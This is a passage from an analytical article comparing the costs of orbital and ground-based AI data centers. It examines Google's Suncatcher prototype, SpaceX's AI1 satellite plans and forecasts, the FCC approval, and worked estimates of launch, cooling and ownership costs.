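The comparison reasonably omits the cost of chips, but it also omits the cost of the satellite, which is a serious gap. The price of electricity on Earth includes building the power plant, while the launch figure covers only delivering the solar panels, not the panels themselves. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that a like-for-like comparison would need better figures for the satellites.

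A Starlink is also an imperfect stand-in for a computing satellite, which must carry servers and large radiators. With launch at $200 per kilogram and a five-year life, a satellite could weigh up to 75 kilograms per kilowatt and still match the most expensive US electricity in the study. To match the cheapest, it could weigh at most 14 kilograms per kilowatt, a third less than the Starlink. The spare chips suggested in the study would add mass.

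In the 2025 announcement, Beals wrote that the cost of "launching and operating" an orbital data center could become comparable to the energy bill of one on the ground, but the paper's calculation doesn't include operating costs.

Matching the electricity bill would not make the whole data center competitive, but a launch price of $200 per kilogram would cut the cost of launching a megawatt of Starlink-type satellites to about $4 million, from about $73 million at $3,600 per kilogram. SemiAnalysis estimates that the facility for a megawatt on the ground costs $12–15 million with a grid connection. The lower launch cost would therefore leave some room for the price of the satellites, and orbit's competitiveness would depend largely on their manufacturing cost, for which Google has published no estimate.

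### Whether Google contradicts itself

On the day of the launch, Beals told NPR that he did not expect orbital computing to become cheaper than computing on Earth within the next five years (before October 2031), according to TechRadar. This is consistent with his team telling Semafor in 2025 that the idea could become economical by 2035.

The head of the satellite project and the head of data-center energy agree that orbit is more expensive today. Corio's estimate is also compatible with the design paper, where the yearly launch cost at $3,600 per kilogram is between 5 and almost 240 times the cost of electricity on the ground, depending on the satellite and the local price of power. That comparison covers only part of the total cost, and there is no sign that Corio took her number from it.

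They would conflict if Corio meant that orbit will still cost close to 100 times as much in the mid-2030s. At $200 per kilogram, the same comparison gives a ratio of about 13 in the worst case and less than 1 in the best. The published accounts don't specify the period, but the simplest reading is that she meant present costs, since Google needs power for its data centers soon.

Her advice to explore every option on Earth first is harder to reconcile with Google already working on satellites. But one refrigerator-sized satellite on a shared rocket can only be a tiny part of the company's capital spending, which chief executive Sundar Pichai said in May he expected to reach $180 billion to $190 billion this year, according to Free Press Journal. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that it makes sense to begin before launch prices fall, because such a project takes a long time to reach a useful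 scale. Starting early is sensible even for someone who thinks the project will probably fail. If prices stay high, Google loses the cost of some experiments. If SpaceX, in which Google's parent company Alphabet owns a stake, makes launches cheap, Google will have years of test results.

Beals and Pichai differ more sharply. Beals told Semafor that, as with all moonshots, "there's no certainty". Pichai told Fox News the same month that he had "no doubt" people would see orbit as a "more normal way to build data centers" in about a decade, as Quartz (2026) reports. The cost study supports Beals's caution because it shows only that one major cost could fall to a tolerable level if SpaceX flies Starship about every two days for ten years.

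## The argument for computing in orbit

SpaceX is far more optimistic than Google. On or about October 31, 2026, a few days after Corio's talk, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the compute SpaceX deploys to orbit each month would probably overtake deployment on the ground around the end of 2028. He expects orbit to be far ahead in 2029, according to *全球首富马斯克预言：2029 年太空 AI 算力将远超地面算力* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

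Musk wrote the post in response to a financial model by the investor Shaun Maguire. Some news accounts set the post beside Corio's estimate, which makes it look like a rebuttal. Neither Musk nor SpaceX appears to have answered Corio publicly since then.

### What the forecast measures

Musk compared monthly additions of AI computing capacity, so his forecast could come true while nearly all of that capacity is still on the ground. Suppose the ground is 200 GW ahead when the monthly additions become equal, and orbit then adds 6 GW a month while the ground adds 5 GW. Orbit would need another 200 months, almost 17 years, to match the ground's total capacity. IT之家 left the monthly rate out of its headline and made the much bolder claim that computing in space will far exceed computing on the ground in 2029.

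The reported wording also doesn't specify whose ground sites he meant. If he meant SpaceX's own, the threshold is fairly low. Musk said on an October 20 earnings call that the company could add about 10 GW on the ground in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026). That is about 0.8 GW a month. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027* that SpaceX's first computing satellite should average 175 kilowatts of compute. Matching the ground rate would take about 4,800 of these satellites a month.

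If he meant everyone's sites, the threshold is about six times higher. The most optimistic SemiAnalysis forecast for the world outside China works out to about 5 GW a month between 2026 and 2030, or roughly 30,000 satellites a month. SpaceX has just over 11,000 satellites in orbit today, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

### Why SpaceX expects orbit to win

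Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, explained the company's reasoning in an interview with the investor Gavin Baker shortly before SpaceX went public in June. 张 published a Chinese transcript in *IPO前夜，SpaceX CFO详解“五位一体超级闭环”*.

Johnsen began with regulation, saying that people increasingly object to data centers near their homes and that a solar-powered satellite has no neighbors to object. He then said that a solar panel in space collects about five times as much energy as one on the ground, or more.

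The multiple depends mostly on the ground site. A panel in a dawn-dusk orbit receives close to 1,361 watts per square meter all year. The yearly average on the ground, nights included, is much lower:

| Panel on the ground | Average sunlight (watts per square meter) | 1,361 divided by the average |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, good mid-latitude site | 170 | 8 |
| Fixed, sunny desert | 270 | 5 |
| Follows the Sun, sunny desert | 360 | 3.8 |

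These ground averages are approximate. The first row gives the eightfold advantage that Google cites, and the second gives Johnsen's figure. Panels in orbit also run hot and lose output to radiation. If this reduced their energy by a fifth, their advantage over the best desert site would fall to about three times. Three to five times is therefore a fair range for places where a developer would actually build a solar farm.

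A fivefold yield saves money only if the panel costs less than five times as much to build and launch. Johnsen said panels for space are cheaper to make because they face no weather and need no protective glass. That may be true of SpaceX's own panels, but satellite builders commonly put thin glass over their solar cells to block radiation.

The saving on electricity is small compared with the cost of the satellite. Avoiding the wait for a grid connection could be worth much more, if Musk is right about how much computing will earn. He told employees in August that each watt would probably bring in $30 to $50 a year, or $30 million to $50 million per megawatt (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX could make $500 billion in 2028, Elon Musk says*). Building in orbit costs at least $80 million more per megawatt at 2026 prices, which would then equal between one and a half and three years of sales.

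The same calculation gives 16 to 20 years with SemiAnalysis's much lower estimate of the cost of delay. Part of the difference is that Musk's figure is for revenue, and SpaceX would still have to pay for the chips out of that. His figure is also a forecast by someone selling the product. But the higher the profit on each watt, the less a buyer in a hurry should care about Corio's ratio, and this is probably SpaceX's best argument.

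SpaceX also doesn't pay the launch price that its customers pay. If ARK Invest's estimate of $1,000 per kilogram reflects SpaceX's own costs, the company could launch a megawatt of Starlink-type satellites for about $20 million instead of $73 million. SpaceX loses some of this advantage when rockets are scarce, because every flight it keeps for itself is one it can't sell. Google would have to pay the full price, so Corio and Musk could honestly estimate quite different costs for identical satellites.

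Johnsen's remaining premise is that costs are rising on the ground and falling in orbit. He said cooling, land and regulation are getting more expensive on Earth, and electricity isn't getting cheaper. A satellite's main cost, in his argument, is silicon, which should get cheaper as factories grow and chip-making improves. Forecasts of tight US power supplies support his claim about costs on the ground. Cheaper chips don't help the case for orbit much, because they would also lower costs on the ground. They would increase the ratio of orbital to ground costs, since the satellite and its launch, where orbit is at a disadvantage, would make up a larger share of the remaining cost.

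Johnsen also acknowledged the chip shortage. He said worry about supply was the basic motive for Terafab, a Texas complex where SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, plan to make their own chips. Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs both depend on TSMC, so a company that wants to launch 100 GW a year can't count on buying enough of them. Terafab would have to succeed before satellites on that scale could add much to the world's total computing.

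### The AI1 satellite

SpaceX calls its planned fleet Starmind and the first satellite AI1. Johnsen compared AI1 to a server rack in space and described it as an enlarged version of the next Starlink satellite, with the communications equipment swapped for Nvidia chips and a large metal radiator. The satellites would link up by laser, as Starlinks already do.

The satellite design Musk showed in June had solar panels spanning 230 feet (70 meters) and chips that drew an average of 120 to 150 kilowatts, according to Grush and Arroyo (2026), in *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite*. By August the average had risen to 175 kilowatts, with a peak of 250. By then, SpaceX and Nvidia had also adapted the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's AI processors, for use in space. Musk said it was simpler, cheaper, denser and lighter than the ground version.

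Musk considers AI1 easier to design than a Starlink satellite because it is mostly "solar cells, a radiator, and laser links," with no complicated antennas. He has a point about the antennas, but AI1 must shed at least six times as much heat as Google's researchers think a Starlink v2 mini's panels can generate. SpaceX's March reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), lists radiative cooling next to sunlight as an attraction of orbit, and Johnsen called such cooling simple compared with the liquid cooling in data centers on the ground.

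Cooling in orbit is simple in that the radiator needs no water supply. But at 300 kelvin, shedding 175 kilowatts takes about 210 square meters of two-sided radiator, a little more than a singles tennis court, and the spacecraft also has to move the heat there from a rack the size of a large refrigerator. Google's prototype can't cool even one chip continuously, and SpaceX hasn't yet flown anything that shows it can cool 72 chips continuously.

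To reach its eventual goal of 100 GW a year, SpaceX would have to launch about 570,000 AI1 satellites annually, or nearly 1,600 a day. It plans a factory of more than 11 million square feet in Bastrop, Texas, to produce the panels. Launching the satellites is a harder problem. If they weighed as much per kilowatt as a Starlink v2 mini, 100 GW of them would weigh about two million metric tons. Johnsen said Starship could carry 100 tons per flight, so launching them would take more than 20,000 flights a year. He said SpaceX was preparing for thousands. To launch 100 GW a year with that many flights, SpaceX would need satellites several times lighter or much bigger rockets.

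The goal of 100 GW a year also doesn't fit the application for a million satellites. A million AI1s would carry 175 GW, which SpaceX would reach in under two years. If each satellite lasted five years, keeping up that pace would put 500 GW in orbit at once, or almost three million AI1s. SpaceX presumably expects later models to be more powerful. According to Wall, it eventually wants to build satellites on the Moon and fling them into space with electromagnetic launchers.

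### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX was more careful in its Form S-1, the disclosure document that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. In the form, filed on May 20, the company wrote that the orbital program relied on "unproven technologies, or technologies that do not exist". Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026) cites a Reuters report that SpaceX also warned investors about the harsh environment of space and said that orbital computing may never become commercially viable.

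Lawyers write such warnings to protect a company from lawsuits, and nearly every technology firm lists some alarming ones. SpaceX was less cautious elsewhere in the filing, where it put its eventual market at $28.5 trillion, almost $23 trillion of it in AI. Still, companies rarely tell investors that a flagship product depends on technology nobody has invented, and that warning is hard to reconcile with orbital data centers overtaking those on the ground in two and a half years.

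SpaceX's dates have moved around since the filing:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| May 20 | Share-sale filing | Deployment "as early as 2028" |
| Around early June | Johnsen's interview | Demonstration possibly in 2027 |
| August 24 | Musk's post on X | First launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, "significant scale" in 2028 |
| October 31 | Musk's post on X | Monthly additions in orbit pass those on the ground around the end of 2028 |

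The dates in the filing and in Musk's August post could be only a few weeks apart, at the end of 2027 and the start of 2028, so Ehsan's claim that they are at least a year apart overstates the difference. A company could also launch one satellite in 2027 and begin regular deployment in 2028 without contradicting either statement.

The pace after the first launch is much harder to believe. If AI1 flies in late 2027 and the rates cross in late 2028, SpaceX has about a year to go from one satellite to roughly 4,800 a month, even on the easier reading of the forecast. SpaceX took about six years to launch the first 10,000 Starlinks, which were smaller, at an average of around 140 a month. Johnsen admitted that whenever he calls orbital computing a natural next step, his engineers insist he tell people how much work remains.

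### SpaceX's data centers on the ground

SpaceX currently runs about 1.4 GW of AI computing, which it sells to technology companies and AI labs. In August Musk said he wanted 10 GW running by the end of 2027. In October he spoke of adding about 10 GW during 2027, a slightly higher goal that is closer to the 13 GW target SemiAnalysis reported. All of this capacity would be on the ground, since the first AI1 wouldn't launch until late that year.

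Supplying 10 GW would take about 57,000 AI1 satellites. For at least the next year, SpaceX will be doing almost exactly what Corio recommends. Johnsen described the ground sites as a way to test the business before spending heavily on satellites. His customers include Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic's hosting agreement brought SpaceX's annualized revenue from AI infrastructure to $3.75 billion.

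Musk may still believe his forecast, since a company that expected orbit to be cheaper in 2029 would still want to sell computing in 2027, and the profits could pay for the satellites. But if SpaceX builds 10 GW in a year, that would weaken the premise that Earth is running out of room, because other companies with enough money could probably do the same. If SpaceX falls well short because of power or permits, the case for orbit gets stronger.

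### Approval from the FCC

SpaceX filed its application on January 30, and the FCC (2026) opened it to public comment five days later. The FCC's notice quotes SpaceX's description of the fleet as a first step toward a "Kardashev II-level civilization". The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by their energy use. Level II means capturing the whole output of a star, whereas a million AI1s would use less than a quadrillionth of the Sun's output.

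The FCC approved part of the plan on November 25 and deferred a decision on the rest. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) explains that the order covers radio links for backup and emergency control, while lasers remain the main connection between satellites. SpaceX may not interfere with other users of those frequencies and gets no protection from interference they cause. The company asked for altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometers, and the FCC approved 500 to 1,002. The higher orbits are presumably part of what it deferred.

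Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that SpaceX has to deploy one satellite by November 25, 2033, 10% of the fleet by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The FCC sets deadlines like these to keep companies from holding unused frequencies that others could use, so they aren't a forecast of how fast SpaceX will go. They are lenient, since SpaceX could meet the 2035 deadline with 100,000 AI1s, or 17.5 GW, which is less than twice what Musk hopes to add on the ground in 2027 alone.

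The FCC's approval gives some support to Johnsen's argument about regulation, because it took ten months, far less than the usual wait for a grid connection. But SpaceX still needs permission for its launches, and the approval is no evidence that the satellites will work or pay for themselves.

### Crowding and the night sky

Orbital data centers face opposition, as those on the ground do from local residents. SpaceX's application drew about 1,500 objections, according to Ehsan. PBS News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) reports that some scientists responded to the approval with skepticism and alarm.

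Some of the opponents are competitors, including Amazon, which has its own satellite internet business and an obvious interest in slowing SpaceX down. Amazon warned that SpaceX would need to launch 550 replacement satellites a day. A million satellites that each last five years would wear out at a rate of about 548 a day, which is close to Amazon's figure.

Roughly as many old satellites would have to come down each day, and most low-orbit satellites burn up in the atmosphere. If an AI1 weighs as much per kilowatt as a Starlink v2 mini, it weighs about 3.6 tons, and about 2,000 tons of metal and electronics would reenter daily. That is probably far more than the natural dust and meteoroids, which most estimates put at tens of tons a day. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe and sustainable use of space, asked for a technical review, including the effects of reentries and of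 many more launches.

The risk of collisions depends heavily on how operators share the best orbits. The foundation's list of planned orbital data centers includes nine companies, five of them American. Most of these companies want nearly constant sunlight, so they favor orbits near the line between day and night. Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, has asked to launch up to 51,600 satellites.

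Smith points out that satellites can follow that line in either of two directions, crossing the equator northward at 6 a.m. or at 6 p.m. local time. Satellites travelling in the same direction at the same height move slowly relative to each other. Two travelling in opposite directions would meet almost head-on near the equator at about 15 kilometers per second, and debris from a collision would threaten everything else at that height. Operators can avoid this by agreeing on altitudes and directions, and satellites can steer away from each other. But with hundreds of thousands of satellites, even a very low failure rate leaves many that can't steer.

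Astronomers also object, because the satellites would be visible in the night sky. A satellite can be seen from the ground when it reflects sunlight against a dark sky. Most low satellites are in the Earth's shadow for much of the night, but one in a dawn-dusk orbit almost never enters it. An AI1 would also be large, at about 70 meters across. Near the equator, such satellites would be visible mainly in the first couple of hours after sunset and the last couple before sunrise. Farther north or south, they could be visible all night in summer. *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* (CBS News, 2026) quotes one expert as saying that orbital data centers would be visible "from everybody's backyard".

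SpaceX's supporters answer that the satellites would spare communities the noise and other effects of data centers on the ground. That is a benefit, but it shifts some of the burden from the neighbors of a few thousand sites to everyone who looks at the night sky. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval, which it expects to undermine decades of public investment in telescopes.

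The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. The society wants it to consider them anyway, because no other licensing agency can. Unless that changes, SpaceX won't have to pay for harm to astronomy or pollution of the upper atmosphere, and no comparison of the price of a chip-hour in orbit and on the ground will include those costs.

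## Which costs could differ by a factor of 100

The cost ratio between orbital and ground data centers depends on which costs an analyst counts. In a detailed public example at 2026 prices, an orbital data center costs about 3 times as much up front, and about 17 times as much per hour for the facility alone. For the whole data center to cost 100 times as much up front, the satellite and its launch would have to cost 44 times what they do in that example. A hand-built prototype could easily be that expensive per kilowatt, and some of the hardware on the International Space Station was, but a mass-produced fleet almost certainly wouldn't be. Corio hasn't explained her figure, so the calculations here are reconstructions from published prices, not her reasoning.

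### A worked example with 16 chips

Nishball and colleagues estimate the cost of a two-server cluster on the ground and on a satellite. The cluster holds 16 of Nvidia's B300 AI chips and draws 30.5 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis sells the cost model they used, so it benefits if clients think orbital computing is worth studying. But it published enough of the inputs for an outsider to redo the main calculations, and the results match its figures to within a few cents.

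The IT cost is nearly the same, at $980,882 in orbit and $986,158 on the ground. The ground figure includes $15,802 for servicing, which doesn't apply to a satellite. The orbital figure instead includes $10,526 for burn-in, or running the hardware before launch to expose weak parts.

The facility costs $3.1 million in orbit and $382,000 on the ground, a ratio of about 8. Launch accounts for $1.6 million of the orbital cost. At the $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram that Nishball and colleagues give for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, that would launch about a ton of satellite, or 33 kilograms per kilowatt. Including the chips raises the costs to $4.1 million in orbit and $1.4 million on the ground, which lowers the ratio to about 3.

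The gap widens again when the owner spreads the cost of the facility over its life. The usual method treats the cost as a loan. If $C$ is the cost, $r$ the monthly interest rate and $n$ the number of months, then

$$\text{monthly payment} = \frac{C\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}.$$

Nishball and colleagues assume the satellite lasts 5 years and the ground facility 15. They also assume investors want a 15% annual return on the riskier orbital project and 10.3% on the ground facility. The monthly payments are then about $74,000 in orbit and $4,200 on the ground. Per chip, that is $6.29 an hour in orbit against $0.36 on the ground, or about 17 times as much. Having a third of the lifespan only roughly doubles the payment on each dollar, because a longer loan accrues more interest. The higher return adds another 11%.

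This ratio of 17 slightly overstates the extra cost of orbit, because the satellite's price includes its power supply while the ground facility's price excludes electricity. With running costs included, everything except the chips costs $6.65 an hour in orbit, about 12 times the $0.57 it costs on the ground.

The total cost of ownership also includes the chips. They cost $2.00 an hour in orbit and $1.81 on the ground, almost entirely because investors want a higher return in orbit. The total is $8.64 an hour in orbit and $2.37 on the ground, a ratio of 3.6. Electricity for one chip on the ground costs about 18 cents an hour, while the satellite's owner pays 36 cents an hour for ground control and communications. The ground control and communications costs would fall if a large fleet shared them.

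The last adjustment is for unreliable hardware. The levelized cost of compute is the total cost of ownership raised to allow for downtime and spare chips. Nishball and colleagues assume that radiation interrupts the orbital chips 5% of the time and that the owner launches 20% more chips than needed. On the ground, 5% spares are enough. The calculation is

$$\frac{8.64 \times 1.20}{0.95} = 10.91 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2.37 \times 1.05 = 2.49,$$

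in dollars per chip-hour, which gives a ratio of 4.4.

The last column of this table shows how many times more expensive the orbital facility would have to be for each ratio to reach 100, with everything else unchanged.

| What is counted | Orbit | Earth | Ratio | Increase in orbital facility cost needed for a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility, up front | $3.1 million | $0.38 million | 8 | 12 times |
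| Facility and chips, up front | $4.1 million | $1.4 million | 3 | 44 times |
| Facility, per chip-hour | $6.29 | $0.36 | 17 | 6 times |
| Everything except chips, per chip-hour | $6.65 | $0.57 | 12 | 9 times |
| Total cost of ownership, per chip-hour | $8.64 | $2.37 | 3.6 | 37 times |
| Levelized cost, per chip-hour | $10.91 | $2.49 | 4.4 | 31 times |

Google might have to pay more for launch than the example assumes. Its researchers used a price of $3,600 per kilogram, about twice the figure in SemiAnalysis's model. At that price, the orbital facility would cost about $5.1 million, or 13 times as much as the one on the ground, and the ratio of levelized costs would rise from 4.4 to about 6.4.

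### Working backward from 100

A short formula shows how far the chips hold the overall ratio down. If $s$ is their share of the up-front cost on the ground and $f$ is the ratio of the two facility costs, the ratio for the whole data center is

$$R = s + (1-s)f.$$

In SemiAnalysis's example, $s$ is 0.72 and $f$ is about 8, so $R$ is about 3. For $R$ to reach 100, $f$ would have to be about 355. The orbital facility for 16 chips would then cost $136 million, 44 times the $3.1 million in the example. If Corio meant that only the facility costs 100 times more, it would cost $38 million, 12 times the amount in the example.

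Cheaper chips would raise the ratio of orbital to ground costs, but not close to 100. Forethought uses an IT cost of $25.6 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $32 billion in SemiAnalysis's example. The lower figure raises the ratio from 3 to 3.3. Even free chips would raise it only to 8, so a ratio of 100 has to come from the cost of the satellite, its launch or its upkeep.

The price per kilogram is a useful way to judge how likely that is. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, leaves out the chips and asks when a satellite could match a ground facility. The basic condition is

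$$(L + B)\,m \le C,$$

where $L$ is the launch price per kilogram, $B$ is the cost of building a kilogram of satellite, $m$ is the satellite's mass per kilowatt and $C$ is the cost of a ground facility per kilowatt. Turyshev uses 40 kilograms per kilowatt, and $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt for the ground. Launching and building the satellite could then cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram combined, before the owner pays for communications or operations.

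The satellite in SemiAnalysis's example costs about $3,100 per kilogram, roughly half of it for launch. It would have to cost about $38,000 per kilogram for the facility to be 100 times as expensive as one on the ground, and about $136,000 for the whole data center to be. Some traditional spacecraft do cost that much. Communications satellites built one at a time often cost tens of thousands of dollars per kilogram, and science missions can cost well over $100,000. So Corio's figure would be reasonable for an orbital data center built like a traditional satellite, which SpaceX and Google both want to avoid.

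### One-off satellites

Google's prototype may have cost more than 100 times as much as the same computing capacity on the ground. In SemiAnalysis's example, a kilowatt of ground capacity costs about $45,000, including the chips, so the one-kilowatt prototype would be 100 times as expensive if it cost $4.5 million. Google hasn't published what it spent, but a custom satellite the size of a refrigerator could easily cost that much, including launch and testing.

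The ratio per hour of computing would be even higher because of the pauses for cooling. If the satellite ran once per orbit for 15 minutes, it would compute for about a sixth of the time, and each hour of computing would cost about six times as much as on a satellite that ran continuously. If Corio meant the prototype, 100 may be too low, though the prototype's price is not a reliable basis for estimating the cost of a fleet.

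### The space station's radiators

The International Space Station has the best-known large cooling system in orbit. Its main system uses six sets of panels that unfold in space and shed heat carried by liquid ammonia. Together they remove 70 kilowatts of heat, according to *Space Station Heat Rejection Subsystem Radiator Assembly Design and Development* (1995). One current rack of 72 Nvidia chips needs twice that much cooling.

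Nishball and colleagues estimate that the station's radiator system cost $340 million to $500 million, or $4.9 million to $7.1 million per kilowatt. An entire ground facility in their example costs about $12,500 per kilowatt without chips, so the radiators cost roughly 390 to 570 times as much. Including chips in the ground facility's cost lowers the ratio to between about 110 and 160. At the station's prices, radiators alone would therefore put an orbital data center above Corio's ceiling of 100 times the cost on the ground.

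The cost range is plausible but hard to confirm. Boeing (2002) put the price of the P1 truss, a section of the station's backbone that carries three of the six radiators, at about $390 million. That price includes a cart for moving spacewalkers and equipment. Two sections would cost about $780 million, but each also contains miles of wiring, plumbing and electronics, and Boeing doesn't give a separate price for the radiators. According to the magazine Flight International, the manufacturer Loral Vought received $13.3 million just to redesign them. At 11 kilowatts per radiator, the redesign alone cost about $200,000 per kilowatt, or 16 times the cost per kilowatt of a whole ground facility today.

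Weight accounts for only a small part of the cost. Each radiator weighs about 1,000 kilograms, so launching all six today at $1,600 per kilogram would cost just under $10 million. That is about $145,000 per kilowatt, or 12 times the cost of a ground facility, so most of the remaining gap must come from designing, testing and building a few units for a station with people on board.

Newer radiators should be much lighter. Forethought estimates that carbon-fiber panels with special coatings could shed 170 to 360 watts of heat per kilogram, compared with about 13 for the station's. At 170 watts per kilogram, the radiators for one kilowatt would cost about $9,400 to launch at today's price. Nobody has yet flown such panels at the size an orbital data center needs, so the estimate may be optimistic. Turyshev assumes radiators about twice as heavy, at 12.5 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, which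 is still far lighter than the station's.

### Repair and early failure

In NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that upkeep would cost 10 or perhaps 100 times as much in orbit as on the ground. Upkeep is a small part of the cost of a data center on the ground. In SemiAnalysis's example, servicing and the running costs other than electricity make up about 6 cents of the $2.37 total cost per chip-hour.

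Paying 100 times as much for the same upkeep would add $6 an hour, raising the total cost in orbit from $8.64 to $14.64, or about 6 times the cost on the ground. Lucia's factor could therefore be right without the whole data center costing anywhere near 100 times as much. In practice, the satellite's owner would probably skip most repairs, since it makes no sense to pay more for a repair than for a replacement.

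Repairs can be slow even on a station with spacewalkers and a robotic arm. *ISS Radiator Face Sheet Anomaly Investigation and Return to Function*, a NASA presentation, covers damage to the outer skin of a radiator on the International Space Station. Engineers investigated for 16 years before they refilled the radiator's coolant path in 2025. The delay may have been due more to how little they needed that path than to the difficulty of the work, but a company with thousands of satellites couldn't give one radiator that much attention.

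The owner could instead accept the loss of chips that fail. On Earth, between 3% and 6% of the chips in a cluster fail each year in ways that need a technician, according to Nishball and colleagues. Forethought expects an orbital data center to lose about 9% of its computing a year and need about 38% more supporting hardware over five years to compensate. If the owner of SemiAnalysis's satellite bought 38% more of everything, including chips, the ratio of levelized costs would rise from 4.4 to about 5.

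Losing whole satellites could cost more. Turyshev assumes that each satellite has the same chance of failing every year. With a failure rate of $\lambda$ per year and a planned life of $T$ years, the cost of each hour of computing rises by a factor of

$$\frac{\lambda T}{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}.$$

If satellites are planned to last five years, a failure rate of 10% a year raises the cost by 27%, and a rate of 20% raises it by 58%. SemiAnalysis's total cost of ownership would reach 100 times the ground figure only if satellites failed after about two months on average.

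Elbert, Werlé and colleagues (2026) write in *Space-Based Data Centers*, a Boston Consulting Group analysis, that unprotected electronics in low orbit can fail within 30 to 50 days. If whole satellites failed that quickly, orbital data centers would cost well over 100 times as much as those on the ground. But nobody proposes to launch a fleet without shielding, and Google's beam tests suggest that a shielded TPU would absorb far less radiation in five years than it can tolerate.

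### Comparing a satellite with an electricity bill

As Google's energy chief, Corio may have been thinking about the cost of power rather than of a whole data center. In SemiAnalysis's example, the satellite without its chips costs $6.29 per chip-hour, about 35 times the 18 cents the ground owner pays for electricity.

This comparison can reach 100 without extreme assumptions. At a launch price of $3,600 per kilogram, the satellite would cost about $10.35 per chip-hour, or 58 times the electricity bill. Allowing for spares and downtime raises the ratio to 73. If electricity at the ground site cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 8.7, the ratio would then be about 106.

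The comparison isn't fair, because the satellite also replaces the building and the cooling plant. But an energy buyer could easily make it, and the Suncatcher researchers did something similar with launch costs. It probably needs fewer unusual assumptions than any other way to reach a factor of 100 with a satellite designed for mass production, though there is no evidence that Corio used it.

### The cost of moving data

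Communications could also be expensive for some work. Turyshev calculates that a one-megawatt satellite with a single fast laser link could exchange about 15 gigabytes with the ground for each kilowatt-hour of computing. A B300 chip working at that limit would move roughly 23 gigabytes an hour. If a relay company charged 1 cent per gigabyte, the link would cost 23 cents per chip-hour. At $1 per gigabyte, it would cost $23, and the total cost in orbit would be about 13 times the cost on the ground. The ratio would reach 100 at about $10 per gigabyte.

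Most chatbot traffic is far below that limit. In SemiAnalysis's tests, a B300 produced about 5,100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. At four bytes each, that is about 70 megabytes an hour. Questions and uploaded documents would add to this, but the link would still be a minor cost. Video and work that constantly draws on files stored on Earth would use much more data.

### Other estimates for today

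Published estimates of the current cost gap are all far below a factor of 100, but they count different things. Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) summarizes a podcast interview with one of the research firm's analysts, whose estimate excludes the cost of chips. The consulting firm Bain & Company assumes that chips cost the same in orbit and on the ground, and considers a fleet with 100 megawatts of computing.

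| Source | What the estimate counts | Launch price per kilogram | Orbit against Earth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain & Company | Cost per kilowatt of a 100-megawatt fleet | About $600 | Only the difference is given | About 1.5 |
| Elbert and colleagues | 20-year total cost of ownership per megawatt, with chips | About $1,500 | $660–750 million against $230–300 million | 2.5–3 |
| Nishball and colleagues | Levelized cost per chip-hour, with chips | $1,400–1,800 | $10.91 against $2.49 | 4.4 |
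| Futurum Group | Cost per watt, without chips | $1,400 | $75 against $17 | About 4.5 |
| Turyshev | Launch alone against a whole ground facility, without chips | About $3,400 | About $135,000 against $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt | 3.4–13.5 |

Bain's estimate is the lowest, mainly because its launch price is less than half of anyone else's. A price of $600 per kilogram is closer to what a Falcon 9 launch might cost SpaceX than to what it charges customers. Bain also writes that launching a 100-megawatt system at this price would cost more than the computing hardware, which is inconsistent with its other numbers. Bain expects a one-gigawatt system to need about 1,000 launches of 23 tons each, or 23 kilograms per kilowatt. At $600 per kilogram, that is about $14,000 per kilowatt, less than half of what the chips and servers cost in SemiAnalysis's example. Raising the launch price to $1,600 would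 add about $23,000 per kilowatt and bring Bain's ratio to roughly 2.

Elbert and colleagues estimate that a data center costs 2.5 to 3 times as much in orbit as on the ground, but they assume that engineers have already solved the technical and manufacturing problems, so the estimate doesn't apply to anything a company could buy today. They write that GPUs make up about half of the cost in orbit, which would be $330 million to $375 million per megawatt. That is more than their total cost for a ground data center, including chips. The orbital operator in their model must therefore be buying many more chips, presumably because the chips on a failed satellite are lost. If so, IT costs are the same in orbit and on the ground only at launch, and SemiAnalysis's 20% allowance for spares may be too low.

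Futurum's figure of $75 per watt is hard to reproduce. Its analyst, Brendan Burke, gives $22 per watt for the satellite, 40 watts of power per kilogram and a launch price of $1,400 per kilogram. With those inputs, launch would cost $35 per watt and the total would be $57, which would make the ratio 3.4. The other $18 may cover costs that the summary doesn't list.

The $75 per watt excludes chips, while the $100 per watt that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has mentioned for future systems on the ground probably includes them. Burke also finds it encouraging that the $75 is lower, but if an orbital system needs the same chips, it would cost about $158 per watt, which is $58 more than the system on the ground and 1.6 times as much. That ratio is much smaller than 4.5 only because the chips have become so expensive that the satellite is a smaller share of the total cost.

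Turyshev's range is the widest because it covers both cheap and expensive ground sites, but it leaves out the cost of building the satellite, which is about $1,500 per kilogram in SemiAnalysis's example. Adding that would raise the range to between 5 and 20 times the cost on the ground, still excluding chips both in orbit and on the ground. So even compared with the cheapest ground facility, and at the price SpaceX charges its customers, orbit would cost about a fifth of Corio's maximum.

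## How investors and industry responded to the estimate

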